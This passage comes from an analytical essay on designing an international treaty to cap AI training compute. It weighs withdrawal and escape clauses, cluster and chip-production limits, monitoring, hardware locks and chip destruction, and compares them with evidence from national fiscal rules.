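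The cap also has to be far enough above existing training runs for the triggers to give advance warning. When Grok 4 was the largest known run, it had already used half of 10^27 FLOP. If an agreement had set the cap at 10^27 FLOP then, training would have passed both triggers before the agreement was signed.

### Leaving the agreement

Both drafts have no end date, but they let a party leave after 12 months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The notice is longer than the 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, equal to the year in the Outer Space Treaty, and half the notice Japan gave in 1934. Neither draft requires the departing government to say what the events were, although the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Drafters could easily add this requirement. It would give opponents of withdrawal something specific to dispute,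 though it would not stop a determined government, because each government judges its own interests.

North Korea found a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's three-month notice rule. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the announcement one day before the three months were up, and declared in 2003 that it had only one day of notice left. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A compute agreement should state that a country that suspends its notice must restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

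The two drafts also impose a heavy penalty for leaving. During the notice period, the departing country must hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. If a former member tried to build superintelligence, other countries could still act against it, normally starting with sanctions. The drafts also permit sabotage and military strikes as a last resort.

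Requiring a government to give up its chips when it withdraws is meant to make withdrawal pointless for one that wants to train a larger model. But such a government would have little reason to hand over chips it needs, and would be more likely to keep them and violate the agreement. A very harsh exit rule could therefore replace lawful departures with unlawful ones. The other members would then have a legal basis for responding, but a strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. A threat to strike is much more believable against a small country.

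The threat of losing access to chips is similarly limited, because it is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries whose departure would do the most damage. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes that the parties normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. This would be a serious loss for most countries, since so few companies can make these products. But the United States and China both have large chip industries, and each would find it difficult to cut the other off completely.

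### Flexibility short of leaving

A government under too much pressure may break an agreement that allows no exceptions. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner make this argument about trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments don't know when a domestic industry will demand protection so strongly that they cannot refuse. An escape clause lets them suspend their obligations for a while and then return, which makes them more willing to sign and less likely to abandon the agreement. But using the clause has to carry a penalty, or they would use it all the time.

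The earlier game shows why the price matters. Take the state that puts a weight of 0.6 on the next period, gets 3 per period from complying and would get 1 per period in a race. Suppose its one-time gain from exceeding the limit is normally 4 but rises to 7 in one bad year. Without an escape clause, it can exceed the limit that year and get 7 immediately and 1.5 from the race afterwards. That total of 8.5 is more than the 7.5 it gets by complying, so the agreement collapses.

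A clause could let the state lawfully exceed the limit for one period if it pays the others 2. In the bad year, using the clause gives the state 7 − 2 = 5 now and 4.5 from later cooperation. This total of 9.5 is more than it would get by breaking out, so it uses the clause and the agreement survives. In a normal year, using the clause would give it only 4 − 2 + 4.5 = 6.5, so it complies. If the payment were below 1, the state would use the clause even in normal years, and if the payment were above 3, it would break out in the bad year.

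An escape clause suits tariffs better than training runs, because a government can remove a temporary tariff, but a model trained during a temporary exception remains after the exception ends. Barnett points out that nobody has found a way to prove that all copies of a model are gone, and that the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Allowing even one run above the cap could therefore give whoever used the clause a permanent advantage.

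The parties could instead make concessions they can reverse. For example, they might let a country under pressure buy extra chips for a year if inspectors kept the chips disconnected from its training sites. Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions for narrow systems, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the cap. These exemptions would relieve some domestic pressure without letting anyone train a larger general-purpose model, although developers would have a strong incentive to describe their models as narrow.

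Another form of flexibility is a limited term. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Barbara Koremenos argues that states unsure how the gains from an agreement will be divided can sign for a fixed period, learn how it works and then renegotiate. Her main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several governments without nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, did not want to commit forever, so the negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a conference would decide how long to extend the treaty. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

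The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let its 1995 conference extend the treaty indefinitely or for further fixed terms, but not end it. A compute cap could likewise come up for review after a few years and stay in force unless the parties agreed on a new one. That would let governments renegotiate without a fixed end date. A fixed end date makes breaking out tempting, and New START's limits expired this way when the two governments had agreed on nothing to replace them.

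### Limits on clusters and chip production

Physical limits can slow even a government that has decided to leave the cap, because building data centres and manufacturing chips takes time. This gives other countries longer to respond before the model is finished.

The parties could limit how many chips can work together. With clusters of at most about 79,000 H100s, a breakout at any single site would take about a year to reach a cap of 10^27, compared with six weeks at New Carlisle. Operators of larger sites could keep them open but would have to divide them and restrict the connections between the parts. The sites could still serve customers, because a finished model runs on a small number of chips.

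If chips are divided into separate clusters, a government could reconnect them much faster than it could build a new data centre. Inspectors would have to watch the connections continuously, because cables are much easier to install than chips. Better methods for training across several clusters would also make the division less effective. Scher and colleagues address this by counting chips that are networked to work together as one cluster, and by including total memory as well as speed in their definition of a cluster.

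Chips would accumulate under the cap, making a breakout more tempting every year. A limit on chip production would address this, but Scher and colleagues don't propose one. They would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre and halt production only where tracking was impossible. They estimate that if countries decommissioned the existing chips and the factories, rebuilding the infrastructure might take a decade or more. They decided against decommissioning because they want people to keep using today's AI.

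Davidson of Forethought prefers to stop the growth in chips first. The main objection is that a limit on all AI chips would make AI more expensive for hospitals, schools and businesses that have no interest in training large models, so it would create many more opponents than a cap on the largest runs. The parties could limit the price increase by exempting chips that have one finished model's weights built into them and cannot run anything else. Plan A would add chips like these to the reserves that each country keeps if the deal fails.

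### Chips in monitored sites

Both drafts require countries to place every cluster above 16 H100s in a declared facility within 120 days, update their register of chips every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners can keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. This addresses secret training, and it speeds up the response to an open breakout because inspectors know which buildings to watch.

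A high cap would allow much larger clusters to go unmonitored. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would need about 79 years to perform 10^27 operations. A high-cap agreement could therefore exempt most small companies and universities from monitoring, at least until better algorithms made smaller clusters a concern.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, governments would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, trusted by both sides, that could check computations without exposing private information.

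Inspectors also need access to undeclared sites. Under the Scher agreement, a country must admit them within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council, up to 20 times a year. But that decision needs consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for this. A majority vote, as in the other draft, would remove the veto, but the two countries would be less likely to accept it.

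Many readers of Plan A objected to the surveillance. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the plan tracks chips so that both countries know where they all are and neither can cheat. The critic of Plan A's bargaining procedure worries instead that governments could read what passes through the monitored data centres. He says the plan would allow only the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, a tiny share of the total, to be used for AI with a full guarantee that companies keep no record of customers' requests.

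This objection is weaker against a simple cap on training. Inspectors would have to distinguish a large training run from ordinary use, and could often do so from power consumption and network traffic without reading anyone's messages. The objection would get stronger if governments began to limit what people could do with existing models. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, so some of the intrusion seems optional.

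### Limits built into the hardware

The parties could also build restrictions into the chips. If Anyone Builds It would let inspectors limit the speed of connections between chips, the rate of calculation or the numerical precision, so that a data centre could serve customers but not train large models. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures but leave them out of their own text. One is a licence that a chip must renew regularly with the approval of several countries. Another is a pair of kill switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

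These measures are the most direct way to penalize leaving, because the chips of a country that left would switch off. They would also address the objection that nobody gives up chips voluntarily. But a rival with a kill switch could use it in a dispute unrelated to AI. The critic of Plan A suggests that China might switch off everyone's chips because its economy depended on them less. A hacker who gained control of the switch could cause the same damage.

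Reliable locks are also some years away. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing them would take two to five years, and think fitting them to existing chips would take another one to two. At fivefold annual growth, training compute would increase 125-fold in three years, the shortest total under these estimates. A cap signed before the work began would therefore have to be more than a hundred times the compute of today's largest run to stay ahead of frontier training until the locks were ready. Governments could avoid most of that delay by funding the development now, without any agreement.

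### Destroying chips if the deal ends

Plan A would go further, with both countries destroying most of the chips if the deal broke down. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, explains why each country's new data centres would be close to its rival. Neither country could defend its data centres there, so each would destroy its own as it withdrew, to keep the rival from taking them. If the sites were further away, the countries might fight over them, one might keep its chips, or both might decide that destroying them was too much trouble.

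Each country's reserves are meant to stop either side from gaining if the agreement breaks down. The author considers a breakdown a greater danger than a secret project, and puts the chance of such a project overtaking the participants at roughly 20%.

Forethought's Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat, and also argues that it would have to extend well beyond data centres. If the chip factories survived, a country could quickly replace what it had lost, so the others would have to destroy the factories too, and then the robots that could rebuild them. By then, these targets might make up most of the physical economy. If Europe caught up as a third power, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and some within reach of China, and neither country could disable all of them alone. A country could also copy its models and algorithms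 to another location before anyone reached the data centre.

For a cap on training alone, the parties could apply the arrangement only to the few largest sites built after signing. They would have less to lose than under Plan A, so the threat would be more believable, but the chips outside the arrangement could still support a breakout. Neither government seems likely to accept even this version soon, because both treat computing power as a strategic asset. Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to American chips as recently as November 2026.

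### Evidence from limits on government borrowing

Nobody has tested these provisions on compute, but economists have measured how often governments keep to numerical limits on their own budgets. Wolf Heinrich Reuter, in *When and Why Do Countries Break Their National Fiscal Rules?* (2019), examined 51 national rules in 20 EU countries from 1995 to 2015. Governments complied about half the time, and more often where an independent body monitored and enforced the rule. Countries that control their budgets better may also be more willing to create such bodies, so the bodies might not explain all of the difference in compliance.

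A limit that governments often break can still affect what they do. In an earlier study of 23 national rules, *National Numerical Fiscal Rules* (2015), Reuter also found that governments complied around 50% of the time, but budgets moved towards the limits even in years when governments missed them. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender found a similar effect in *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018), a study of the EU's limit on deficits of 3% of national income. The limit made both surpluses and large deficits less common, because governments gathered near the permitted maximum. Developers might also gather near the maximum under a compute cap, as navies did with their cruisers.

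The EU's experience with penalties supports independent enforcement. In November 2003, European finance ministers suspended the deficit procedure against France and Germany, the euro area's two largest economies, although both were over the limit. A 2011 reform made penalties harder to block by letting them take effect unless a large majority of governments voted against them. But in 2016 the EU set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero.

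Germany also made a limit hard to change. In 2009 it wrote a ceiling on structural borrowing, 0.35% of national income for the federal government, into its constitution, so raising it required a two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament. An escape clause let parliament suspend the ceiling in emergencies, which it did for four years from 2020. In 2023 the constitutional court stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing to other purposes. Then, in March 2025, the outgoing parliament exempted most defence spending from the ceiling and created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure. Its leaders hurried because opponents would hold more than a third of the seats in the new parliament a week later. The two-thirds rule had made the ceiling harder to raise for years, but it did not prevent an increase when parties that still had enough votes agreed on one.

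These compliance rates are of limited use for predicting whether a compute cap would hold. A compute cap should be easier to keep in one respect, because a developer has to decide to begin a large training run, whereas a recession can push a deficit over the limit without anyone choosing to break the rule. But courts and voters can punish a government that breaks its own budget rule, while no court could compel the United States or China to remain under an international cap. A government that misses its deficit target can also borrow less the next year, so a budget rule that it keeps half the time may still be worth having. A compute cap could fail after a single violation, because the model would still exist after the developer went back to smaller runs.
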